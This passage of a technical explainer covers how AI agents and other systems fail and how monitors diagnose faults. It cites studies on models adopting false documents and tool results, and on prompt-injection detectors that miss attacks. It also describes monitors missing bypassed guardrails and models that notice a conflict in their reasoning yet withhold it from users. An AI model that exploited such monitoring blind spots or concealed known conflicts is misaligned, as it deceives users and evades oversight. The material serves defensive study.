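Models were more likely to reject large errors, but rejecting a false document doesn't always lead to the right answer. In one example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 mg, when it was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg. It rejected one that gave 300 mg, but then returned to its own wrong figure of 20 mg.

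Newer models still have this problem. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote a true and a false passage for each of 3,629 questions about dated news events. One prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge. Another told them to check the passage, then answer from it or decline. The results below are for events before the models' training ended:

| Model | Prompt | Adopted the false answer | Correct with the true passage |
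|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Use both | 42.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Check the passage | 74.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | Use both | 33.9% | 85.8% |
| o4-mini | Check the passage | 87.0% | 64.2% |

The second prompt also gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge, so the request to check probably didn't cause the harm. In a separate comparison on 902 later events, the model adopted more false answers when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check, and adding the check reduced that number. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge restored at least 82% of the right answers lost on the earlier events.

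This remedy works only if the model can answer the question correctly without a passage. On questions about events after their training, the models answered at most 10% correctly without one. When prompted to use both sources, they adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers.

### Telling the user about a conflict

A model can also report the conflict and let the user decide. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, do this. They used only questions that every model reliably answered correctly, and added a document that supported a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so they sometimes identified the conflict without telling the user.

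In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The models themselves rated plausibility, so experts might rank the documents differently. But the result suggests that models give the fewest warnings about the errors users are least likely to notice.

### Rejecting true corrections

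A model that ignored every document would avoid adopting false ones, but it also couldn't learn from true ones that it was wrong. When Lai and Huang gave models true passages about events after their training and prompted them to use both sources, the models still failed to give the right answer 13% to 28% of the time. Those failures include refusals and unrelated mistakes as well as rejected corrections.

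In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small models judged whether to accept new claims. Phi-4 accepted 99% of true new facts that came with a source, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted 65%. Neither accepted any that came without a source. A judge this strict keeps out many lies, but it also rejects a correct eyewitness report that nobody has published yet.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to give up right answers when a user objects can also weaken its tendency to correct wrong answers when the user supplies evidence. Tests therefore need true corrections as well as false documents.

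### Checking tool results

A schema specifies the fields a tool result must contain and the type of each one, so a schema check can reject a price given as "blue" or a result with no currency. The range and consistency rules for outputs also work on tool results, but a wrong price of the usual type and size will pass all of these checks.

Agents often miss wrong tool results that look normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors, such as time-outs, but only 58.8% of wrong values in the normal format. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases with no fault. Telling two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check every result made no significant difference.

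In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools and replaced part of each result with false content. The middle column shows how often agents repeated plausible false content in their answers. The last column counts only tasks the model could do correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adopted the false content | Adopted it despite knowing the answer |
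|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another language model, summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that does arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The plausible false search results were often values that had once been true, which suggests that stale data are especially hard to catch. Agents adopted unrelated values, such as "11" as the name of Germany's chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. Even when the arithmetic tool's answers were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, agents adopted 24.5% of them.

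Yang and colleagues, unlike Kraishan, found that prompts asking for verification reduced these mistakes with all three tools. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so an operator can't assume that such prompts will work elsewhere. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication begins when an agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it, before any retries, which is a reason to check results before the model reads them.

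Some checks can expose a wrong result even when the right one is unknown. Suppose a catalogue contains 250 human tissue samples, and an agent queries how many are from the liver. The harness runs two more queries, one for the number of human samples not from the liver and one for the total number of human samples. If the service works, it might return 40, 210 and 250, and the first two add up to the third. If it ignores the tissue filter, it returns 250 all three times, and the first two no longer add up to the third.

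In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) built a harness that uses this check. They also tested 15 public research services and found silent faults in 11, including ignored filters that made counts up to 691 times too large.

Finding the fault was not enough to stop agents from using the result. A language-model judge that received the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of healthy ones. The agents still reported the suspect count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Across seven open models, the response to a failed check mattered far more than the check alone:

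| Response | Wrong answers in faulty runs |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
| Withhold the result | 1.7% |

Withholding the result did not reduce accuracy on healthy runs. In faulty runs, agents mostly said they could not determine the count, so withholding the result prevented wrong answers without recovering right ones. The check also misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent. If the whole catalogue is a year out of date, all three counts may be wrong and still add up. On types of fault that Dip and colleagues had not designed for, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

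### Detecting planted instructions

A separate classifier can scan each document or tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code. The table shows four of the detectors. The last three columns give the share of planted instructions each one caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

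| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default threshold | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard's training data included full examples from BIPIA, while Horizon-Labs trained on text resembling agents' tool output. Liu concludes that a detector works best on inputs in the same form as its training data. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged even the message "Password updated", and its false alarms would have stopped about 60% of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

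Even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will interrupt nearly 10% of tasks if the agent reads ten harmless results per task and the errors are independent. If planted instructions are rare, most of the detector's alarms will be false.

Other tests also found unstable results. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) measured detection rates of only 0.9% to 12.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate on a mixture of benchmarks. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which used long documents, two of nine detectors flagged everything and two flagged nothing. The results of language-model judges depend heavily on their prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested one judge with four prompt wordings, and its detection rate ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms.

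These detectors work less well against attackers who adapt to them than in tests with fixed attacks. They also look for commands, so they will miss a planted falsehood that contains none, such as a fake price.

### A price ten times the usual one

Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory. It remembers that a pump seal costs $40, but the price tool returns $400. The price may have risen, the tool may be wrong, or the agent's memory may be wrong. The harness first checks the currency and pack size, since $400 would be normal for a pack of ten, but finds that the price is for one seal.

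The harness then looks for evidence independent of both the tool and the agent's memory. Last month's invoice shows $40, which supports the agent's memory, but a second supplier with its own price data quotes $395 today, which supports the tool.

To weigh them, suppose that out of 1,000 earlier surprises of this size, the tool was wrong in 600, the agent's memory in 380, and the price had really risen in 20. Suppose also that an invoice supports the remembered price in 95% of cases when the memory is right and 1% when it is wrong. A second supplier supports the tool's price at the same rates. Multiplying the number of cases by these probabilities gives:

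| Cause | Earlier cases | Cases left after the invoice | Cases left after the second quote | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | 600 | 570 | 5.7 | 21% |
| Memory is wrong | 380 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 13% |
| Price has risen | 20 | 19 | 18.1 | 66% |

Given only the invoice, the probability that the tool is wrong is 96%. It isn't higher because the invoice is a month old and the price may have risen since. The second quote makes a real price rise the most likely explanation. If that quote had been $41, the probability that the tool was wrong would have been above 99.9%.

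The calculation depends on the second supplier being independent. If both prices come from the same data feed, a wrong price from the tool will probably appear in the second quote too. If the chance of that is 95%, the tool still has a 96% chance of being wrong after the second quote. The provenance record should show whether the two prices come from the same feed.

Even with an independent quote, there is about a one in three chance that the price has not risen, so the harness should hold the order and show a buyer both prices, the invoice and their sources. If the factory can't wait, the buyer may decide to pay $395, but the agent should not change its stored price until someone confirms the new one.

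## Working out which kind of failure has occurred

The factory's purchasing harness could compare three causes for the strange price because someone had listed them in advance. In a system with many parts, a monitor must first work out which faults could have produced the evidence. It can then compare their probabilities and, if more than one remains plausible, run a test to tell them apart.

### Explanations that fit the evidence

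Consistency-based diagnosis starts from a description of how each part of a system should behave. A program uses the description to predict the outputs. If an output differs from its prediction, the program looks for sets of faulty parts that would explain the difference. In 1987, Reiter, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proposed a general theory for such problems. A standard example, which de Kleer and Williams (1987) used, is a circuit of three multipliers (M1 to M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). With inputs A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3, it should compute:

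```
M1:  X = A × C = 6
M2:  Y = B × D = 6
M3:  Z = C × E = 6
A1:  F = X + Y = 12
A2:  G = Y + Z = 12
```

The measured outputs are F = 10 and G = 12, so something is wrong. The program looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. There are two:

1. **M1, M2 and A1.** If all three worked, F would be 12.
2. **M1, M3, A1 and A2.** If M3 and A2 work, Y must be 12 − 6 = 6, whatever the state of M2. If M1 and A1 work too, F would again be 12.

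Every explanation must include at least one part from each conflict. Four explanations do this without including an unnecessary part:

| Faulty parts | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| M1 | It produced 4 instead of 6 |
| A1 | It added 6 and 6 and got 10 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 produced 4, and M3 produced 8, which hid the error at G |
| M2 and A2 | M2 produced 4, and A2 added 4 and 6 and got 12 |

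The correct output, G, narrows the search as much as the wrong one. It rules out M2 as the only faulty part, because an error in M2 would have made G wrong too. An engineer who traced back only from the wrong output would suspect M2 as much as M1.

The program needs only a description of how working parts behave, so it can diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before. But without a description of how parts break, it can't reject an explanation that needs an unlikely coincidence, such as an error in M3 that exactly cancels one in M2. The search can also become very large, because five parts have 32 possible combinations of working and faulty, and 30 parts have more than a billion. Programs for large systems therefore often look only for the smallest or most probable explanations.

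This analysis assumes that the circuit received the right inputs. Suppose that input A comes from a sensor, and the circuit received 2 instead of 3. Then X is 4, F is 10 and G is 12, as measured, although all five parts worked. A false value at A is therefore a possible single cause, along with M1 and A1. No other input can explain the result alone, because a false value at B, C or D would also have changed G, and E has no effect on F.

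Measuring X can't distinguish a false input from a faulty M1, because X is 4 in both cases. The engineer also has to measure the value that reached M1 and compare it with an independent source.

The same reasoning works when a part stops. If G arrives but F never does, M2 and M3 must have delivered their values, so the break is at M1, A1 or input A.

### Weighing the explanations

Suppose each of the circuit's five parts has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and the inputs are correct. Any single fault is then about 100 times as likely as any particular pair of faults. Counting only the four explanations in the table, M1 and A1 each have a probability of 49.5%, and each pair has 0.5%.

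Bayes' theorem can compare the three kinds of failure in the same way. In this invented example, 20% of a vehicle's past failures were non-function, 50% were wrong output and 30% were unreliable input. The vehicle has failed again, and a monitor reports that two of the vehicle's sensors disagree. Such a disagreement accompanies 5% of non-function failures, 10% of wrong outputs and 80% of unreliable inputs.

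| Kind of failure | Share of past failures | Chance of a sensor disagreement | Product | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-function | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Wrong output | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Unreliable input | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 80% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.30. Before the disagreement, wrong output was the most likely kind of failure, but now unreliable input is nearly five times as likely.

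The result depends on each kind's share of past failures as well as on the new evidence. If unreliable input had accounted for only 5% of earlier failures and wrong output for 75%, the same disagreement would leave wrong output the most likely kind, at 60%. Engineers usually take these shares from incident records, which leave out failures that nobody noticed and repeat any mistakes in earlier diagnoses.

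The calculation also assumes that exactly one kind of failure has occurred. But fog can block a camera's view while the software also has a fault, and a three-row table has no row for that combination. It has no row for a false alarm either, so unless a failure is certain, the table needs a fourth row for a healthy system.

The monitor adds evidence by multiplying by further likelihoods, as the purchasing harness did. Two alarms from the same sensor log should count as one piece of evidence.

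### Choosing a test

When two explanations remain about equally likely, the most useful test is one that would give a different result for each. For the circuit, de Kleer and Williams recommend measuring X, the only measurement that separates M1 from A1. If X is 4, M1 is faulty (or input A is, if the inputs are in doubt). If X is 6, M1 is working and the probability that A1 is at fault rises to 98%. Measuring Y would be almost useless, because it would be 6 in about 99% of cases, leaving M1 and A1 equally likely to be at fault.

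For the three kinds of failure, a **known-answer test** often separates the leading explanations. The monitor runs the system on a stored input whose correct output is already known. To test a car's obstacle detector, it might replace the live camera image with a stored picture of a pedestrian:

- If no answer arrives in time, the detector has stopped.
- If the detector misses the pedestrian, the detector is faulty.
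- If it finds the pedestrian, the live image becomes the main suspect.

The third result is weaker than the other two, because a detector can find one pedestrian and miss the next. In the invented example, suppose the system fails the test in 90% of non-function cases, 60% of wrong-output cases and 2% of unreliable-input cases.

| Kind of failure | Before the test | If the system passes | If it fails |
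|---|---|---|---|
| Non-function | 3% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Wrong output | 17% | 8% | 68% |
| Unreliable input | 80% | 92% | 11% |

Running a system on an earlier input that worked can test whether the current input is at fault. If that diagnosis was already likely, a pass only strengthens it, but a failure points to the system instead. During the Cloudflare outage, a proxy running on an earlier feature file would have worked normally, which would have pointed to the new file as the cause.

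Known-answer tests miss most intermittent faults. On the faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues tested, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong. At that rate, a system would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

A test with a stored input checks only the parts of the system that the input passes through. For example, a stored picture inserted after the camera can't reveal a dirty lens or a loose cable.

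A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so the test question needs a short answer or one with a property that a program can check. If the model learned a published test question during training, it could answer that question correctly but fail on similar new ones. A stored answer can also go out of date, which makes a working system appear to fail.

A second test closes part of the gap by doing the reverse. It gives the suspicious live input to another system that the operator has reason to trust. Together, the two tests give four combinations:

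| Stored input on the suspect system | Live input on the trusted system | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Same odd result | The live input |
| Wrong answer | Normal result | The suspect system |
| Right answer | Normal result | An intermittent fault, or one that only some inputs trigger |
| Wrong answer | Same odd result | Two separate faults, or one that both systems share |

The diagnosis in the first row is safe only if the two systems differ. Two copies of the same model will make the same mistake on an accurate picture, and the operator will wrongly blame the camera.

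### Diagnostic graphs for vehicle perception

A driverless car has little time for extra tests, so its monitor must get as much information as possible from comparisons it can run continuously. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built such a monitor for obstacle-detection software and applied it to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

Apollo has separate detectors for lidar (which measures distance with lasers), camera and radar, and a fourth module that combines their results. Each module's output can be wrong in three ways: it can miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, put an obstacle in the wrong place, or give an obstacle the wrong class. Each module also has one failure mode of its own, such as receiving an image unlike its training data, which brings the total to 16.

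The monitor runs three tests on every pair of outputs, one for each kind of mistake, which gives 18 tests in total. The first test checks whether both outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area both sensors cover. The second checks whether matching obstacles are within 2.5 metres of each other, and the third checks whether they have the same class. A failed test shows that at least one of the two outputs is probably wrong, but not which.

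A diagnostic graph records which failure modes each test covers, along with general rules, such as that a wrong output implies a faulty module. Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of reasoning from it:

- **The smallest explanation.** A program finds the fewest failure modes that account for all the failed tests. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, one camera error explains both results. The program ignores tests that pass, because two detectors may agree on the same mistake.
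- **The most probable explanation.** A method called a factor graph gives each test a chance of missing a failure and a chance of a false alarm, both learned from examples. It then searches for the most probable combination of failures, given all 18 results.
- **A trained network.** A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points in the graph, learns from examples to predict which failure modes are active.

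The factor graph treats each failure mode as a separate reason for a test to fail. If d is the chance that a test detects a failure and a is its chance of a false alarm, then

P(test passes) = product of (1 − d) for each active failure mode and (1 − a) for each inactive one

Suppose d is 0.9 and a is 0.05 for both the camera and the lidar. A test that compares them will fail about 10% of the time when both are right, since 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975. If only the camera is wrong, it will fail 90.5% of the time, since 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. If both are wrong, the formula gives 99%. But the formula can't represent one of the most dangerous cases, in which both sensors miss the same obstacle and the real test passes because they agree.

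The experiments used a driving simulator, which supplies the true position of every object. The ten kinds of scene included a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and two turkeys in the road, with different weather and times of day. The researchers collected 1,650 sets of test results and kept 165 for the final test. They compared their methods with two simple rules. One marks everything a failed test covers as faulty, and the other marks only the less reliable of the two modules, according to a fixed ranking.

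| Method | Failure modes judged correctly | Outputs only | Modules only | Correct on whether anything had failed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.79 ms |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 0.59 ms |
| Blame the less reliable module | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 3.25 ms |
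| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 0.10 ms |

The factor graph was the best at identification overall, but it beat the fixed ranking by less than one percentage point, or about 24 of 2,640 individual judgements. The ranking was better at identifying faulty modules. The paper's discussion gives the factor graph's overall accuracy as 96.72%, but that figure is for outputs alone.

The factor graph was worse than the simple rules at detecting failures, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore suggest using simple rules to detect failures and the factor graph to identify them. Combining results from two successive moments raised the factor graph's accuracy to only 93.6% and increased its running time to 2.53 milliseconds.

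These accuracies look better than they are because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The factor graph found 67% of all real failures, and 85% of the failures it flagged were real. If these two figures cover outputs, as they appear to, they imply that only about 7% of the possible output failures were active at any moment. A monitor that never flagged an output would then have been about 93% accurate.

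Antonante and colleagues also give a formula that limits how many mistakes a method will make on average in future. With n test samples and N failure modes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average future mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the test + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The factor graph misjudged 6.7% of the 16 failure modes on average, or about 1.07 per sample. Adding a margin of 1.69 for sampling error, based on 165 samples and 95% confidence, gives an upper limit of about 2.8 mistakes on average each time the monitor runs. This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and come from the conditions the car will meet in use. The simulated samples were taken 0.3 seconds apart within each drive, so neighbouring ones were probably similar, which would make the true limit higher.

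A stricter guarantee is the number of simultaneous failures the graph can always identify correctly. That number is five if each test fails exactly when something it covers has failed. It falls to three if a test may also pass when everything it covers has failed, and to zero if a test may pass whenever anything has failed. The smallest-explanation method in the experiments was based on this last assumption.

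A further simulation, which was not in the methods' training data, showed a strength and a weakness of comparing sensors. A deer crossed in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision and correctly identified the camera as the faulty sensor. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then moved out of the radar's view. For a few metres the camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

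### Diagnosing faults in systems of agents

In the circuit and the car, each result can be compared with a calculated prediction or another sensor's reading. A system of language-model agents often has neither. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaosBench, a benchmark of how well language models can diagnose such a system from its trace, the record of every call with its timing, status and output.

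The researchers used five small applications, including one that writes database queries and one that writes books. Each has three to five agents and four to nine tools, and every agent ran on the same 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran each application on five tasks without a fault, then repeated every task with each of ten faults. This produced 25 healthy traces and 250 faulty ones. They removed every sign that the faults were deliberate, then asked five models to rank the most likely causes from a list of the ten faults and "no fault".

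Random guessing would name the right fault about 9% of the time. Four open models with up to 14 billion parameters named it 14% to 19% of the time, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, which Zhang and colleagues call a frontier model, named it 24.8% of the time. The table shows how often the right fault was among DeepSeek's first three guesses.

| Fault | Evidence in the trace | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | An error status | 24 |
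| A request to another agent times out | A time-out error | 23 |
| A tool is slow | A delay of 15 seconds | 11 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | An unexpected destination | 10 |
| Another agent is slow | A delay, mixed with the agent's normal working time | 7 |
| A tool's output is altered | Content that differs from a normal run | 4 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | An unexpected tool and unsuitable data | 3 |
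| The same call repeats | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| A guardrail lets a forbidden request through | "Pass" for a request that breaks the policy | 1 |
| An oversized response fills the model's context | An output much larger than normal | 0 |

DeepSeek found 47 of the 50 faults that left an explicit error message, but only 38 of the other 200. Guardrails are checks that should block forbidden requests. The five models together found only 3 of 125 bypassed guardrails, usually answering "no fault". A bypassed guardrail leaves a false "pass" in the trace that looks the same as a real one, and only someone who knows the policy can tell that the request should have been blocked.

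The models also struggled to locate faults. DeepSeek's first guess named the right component in 31% of cases, the best result of the five models. It got both the fault and the component right in 22%. It was better at avoiding false alarms, recognising 22 of the 25 healthy traces as healthy.

Access to a trace of a normal run of the same task helped with some faults. When the researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter model this trace, the share of oversized responses it found rose by 55 percentage points, and the share of slow tools rose by 35 points. But all the models compared became 5 to 15 points worse at recognising altered output, and none improved on bypassed guardrails. A normal trace shows how long a tool usually takes or how much text it returns. It does not contain the policy, so a model that sees "pass" in both traces cannot tell from them whether the guardrail was bypassed.

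The low scores don't show that these faults are impossible to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without worked examples or special training (zero-shot), and they did not test ordinary rule-based checks. Every trace with a repeated call contained at least three identical calls, so a rule that counts them would have found all 25, while DeepSeek found 2. The rule would need exceptions for routine repetition, because one trace with a different fault contained 1,591 identical checks of a message queue.

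Results are also likely to be worse in practice, because real systems can have more agents and several faults at once. Even these small applications produced traces with a median length of about 108,000 tokens, so most of the models could read only a summary with one line per step. When the researchers repeated the test, DeepSeek's first guess changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

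### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In a moving vehicle, a mistaken diagnosis can cause injury within seconds. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and then dragged her along the road.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers. Parts of the engineers' report are blacked out, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

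| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The taxi loses track of her, and afterwards recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking at once would have avoided hitting her |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer because something unidentified is in its way |
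| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classes this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip makes the software begin another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

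The taxi's first wrong diagnosis was to classify the collision as a side impact. According to passages of the engineers' report quoted in Luu's notes on the case, the collision software relied on an inaccurate record of the pedestrian's position and placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its milder response to a side collision was to pull over to the edge of the road. Koopman adds that the taxi's own body blocked its lidar's view of the area close to it, and that an error in its map contributed to the decision to move.

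Wrong output from the tracking software had become unreliable input to the collision software. The engineers found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, meaning that everything ran as designed. A known-answer test of the collision software would therefore probably have passed, unless it included a person the sensors lost just before impact.

The second wrong diagnosis helped. According to Luu's notes, the taxi's systems reported a failed wheel speed sensor because the wheels were turning at different speeds. The sensor was working correctly, and one wheel was spinning, as a wheel does on ice, because it was against the pedestrian's leg. The taxi stopped without recognising that anyone was trapped, but without that alarm it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

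The software's two conclusions, a side impact and a broken sensor, require two unrelated events within four seconds. A person under the car explains both the impact and the spinning wheel, as well as why the left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but never classified or tracked them, and nothing in the taxi's design combined this evidence to reach the better explanation.

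People were slow to understand what had happened too. Remote assistants working for a contractor connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian on its hood. Even so, Cruise's incident team rated the crash as minor at 9:49 p.m., 20 minutes after it happened, and did not raise the rating to the highest level until 11:31. An employee worked out from the remote assistants' data that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and reported this in the company's chat channel at 3:45 a.m.

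Koopman recommends that after a collision a driverless car wait briefly for a remote assistant, and not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. This is because a system should not always act on the most likely diagnosis. Suppose the taxi had been 95% sure that nobody was under it. Moving would have been the better choice only if dragging a person were less than 19 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes.

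## When the checker may itself be faulty

All the tests described so far need a working part to compare the results, and that part can fail too. Suppose a processor tests itself by adding 2 and 2 and comparing the sum with a stored 4. If the comparison circuit is stuck on "equal", the processor will report no fault whatever its adder produces. A second checker could test the first, but it may be faulty too. Engineers therefore try to make the part they have to trust smaller, or arrange the checks so that a faulty part can't mask its own fault.

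### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof assumes that such a checker exists and constructs a program to defeat it. The new program runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong either way. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as always giving the right output.

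These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct or to check a single run. A monitor can confirm that a list is in order without establishing whether the program that sorted it always works, and a watchdog can reset a computer after 100 milliseconds whether or not the program would have finished. A checker can also return "unknown" in hard cases.

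Undecidability would limit even a checker that never broke down. The checker may also be broken, which for many systems is the more pressing problem.

### Units that test each other

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied computers whose units test one another. In their model, a healthy unit always gives the right verdict on the unit it tests, while a faulty unit's verdict may be right or wrong.

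Suppose three units form a ring in which A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If A is the only faulty unit, B correctly passes C and C correctly fails A. A's verdict on B could go either way:

| Test | Results if A passes B | Results if A fails B |
|---|---|---|
| A tests B | Pass | Fail |
| B tests C | Pass | Pass |
| C tests A | Fail | Fail |

An engineer who knows that at most one unit is faulty can identify it as A in both cases. If A passes B, the only failed test is C's test of A, so either A or C is faulty. If C were faulty, B would be healthy and would have failed C, so the faulty unit must be A. If A fails B, there are two failed tests, C's test of A and A's test of B. A fault in B alone can't explain why C failed A, and a fault in C alone can't explain why A failed B, so the faulty unit must again be A.

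The diagnosis is reliable only if at most one unit is faulty. If A and B are both faulty, A may pass B and B may fail C, while C correctly fails A. The ring could produce the same results if C were the only faulty unit, so the engineer would replace C, the only healthy one. If all three tests pass, the units are either all healthy or all faulty.

Preparata and colleagues proved two conditions that any system must meet if one set of results is to identify up to t faulty units:

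- **The system needs at least 2t + 1 units.** Suppose four units include two faulty ones. The healthy pair pass each other and fail the faulty pair. If the faulty pair also pass each other and fail the healthy pair, the results are symmetrical and nobody can tell which pair to believe.
- **At least t other units must test each unit.** If two units may be faulty and only one unit tests B, that tester may be faulty, and then there is no reliable evidence about B.

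Meeting both conditions isn't always enough. Suppose four units form two pairs, and the units in each pair test only each other. This arrangement meets both conditions for one fault, but if the units in a pair fail each other, either could be the faulty one. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that the two conditions are sufficient when no two units test each other. Five units that each test the next two around a circle meet this requirement, so their ten results are enough to identify any two faults. A simple ring of five, where each unit tests only the next, uses five tests. If two units are faulty, the results always identify at least one of them, though not always both, so an engineer can replace that unit and run the tests again.

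Something also has to read the results. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted the method to self-driving cars and led to the same researchers' diagnostic graphs. It assigns this job to an external entity. If the units must instead agree among themselves by exchanging messages, a faulty one can send different results to different neighbours. The group then needs at least 3t + 1 units to tolerate t faulty ones, unless its messages carry unforgeable signatures.

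The model is a poor fit for language models that review each other. It assumes that a healthy tester never makes a mistake, but a language model with no software or hardware defect may still pass a wrong answer. Having 2t + 1 reviewers therefore does not provide the guarantee.

### Programs that check and correct themselves

A partly faulty program can sometimes help expose its own mistakes. In the 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed program checkers, which test a program's answer to one input, as Freivalds' check does for matrix products. A checker may also call the program again on related inputs.

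One of their examples concerns two networks of points and lines. The networks are the same if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose a program claims that two networks, G and H, are different. The checker then does the following:

1. It secretly picks G or H at random and shuffles the labels on its points.
2. It asks the program whether the shuffled network is the same as G.
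3. It rejects the program's claim if the answer doesn't match the secret choice.

If G and H are different, a correct program will always identify which network the checker picked. If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no information about which one was picked, so the program will be right only half the time on average. The chance that a false claim that they differ will pass 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

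Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld went further and showed how to get right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. Their method works for a linear function, meaning one where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). It never has to trust the program's answer to x, because

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A program should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. For 12 it should return 84, but a fault makes it return 48. All its other answers are right, so it is wrong on 1% of inputs. The corrector picks a random r, say 55, and runs the program on 12 + 55 = 67 and on 55. The program returns 69 and 85. The corrector subtracts 85 from 69 to get −16, then adds 100 to bring the result back into range, which gives 84.

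A try goes wrong only if one of its two calls hits the bad input. Since r and 12 + r are both random, each call has a 1% chance of doing so, and each try is therefore right at least 98% of the time. If the corrector makes five tries with fresh values of r and takes the majority answer, it fails only if at least three tries go wrong. The chance of that is about 0.008%.

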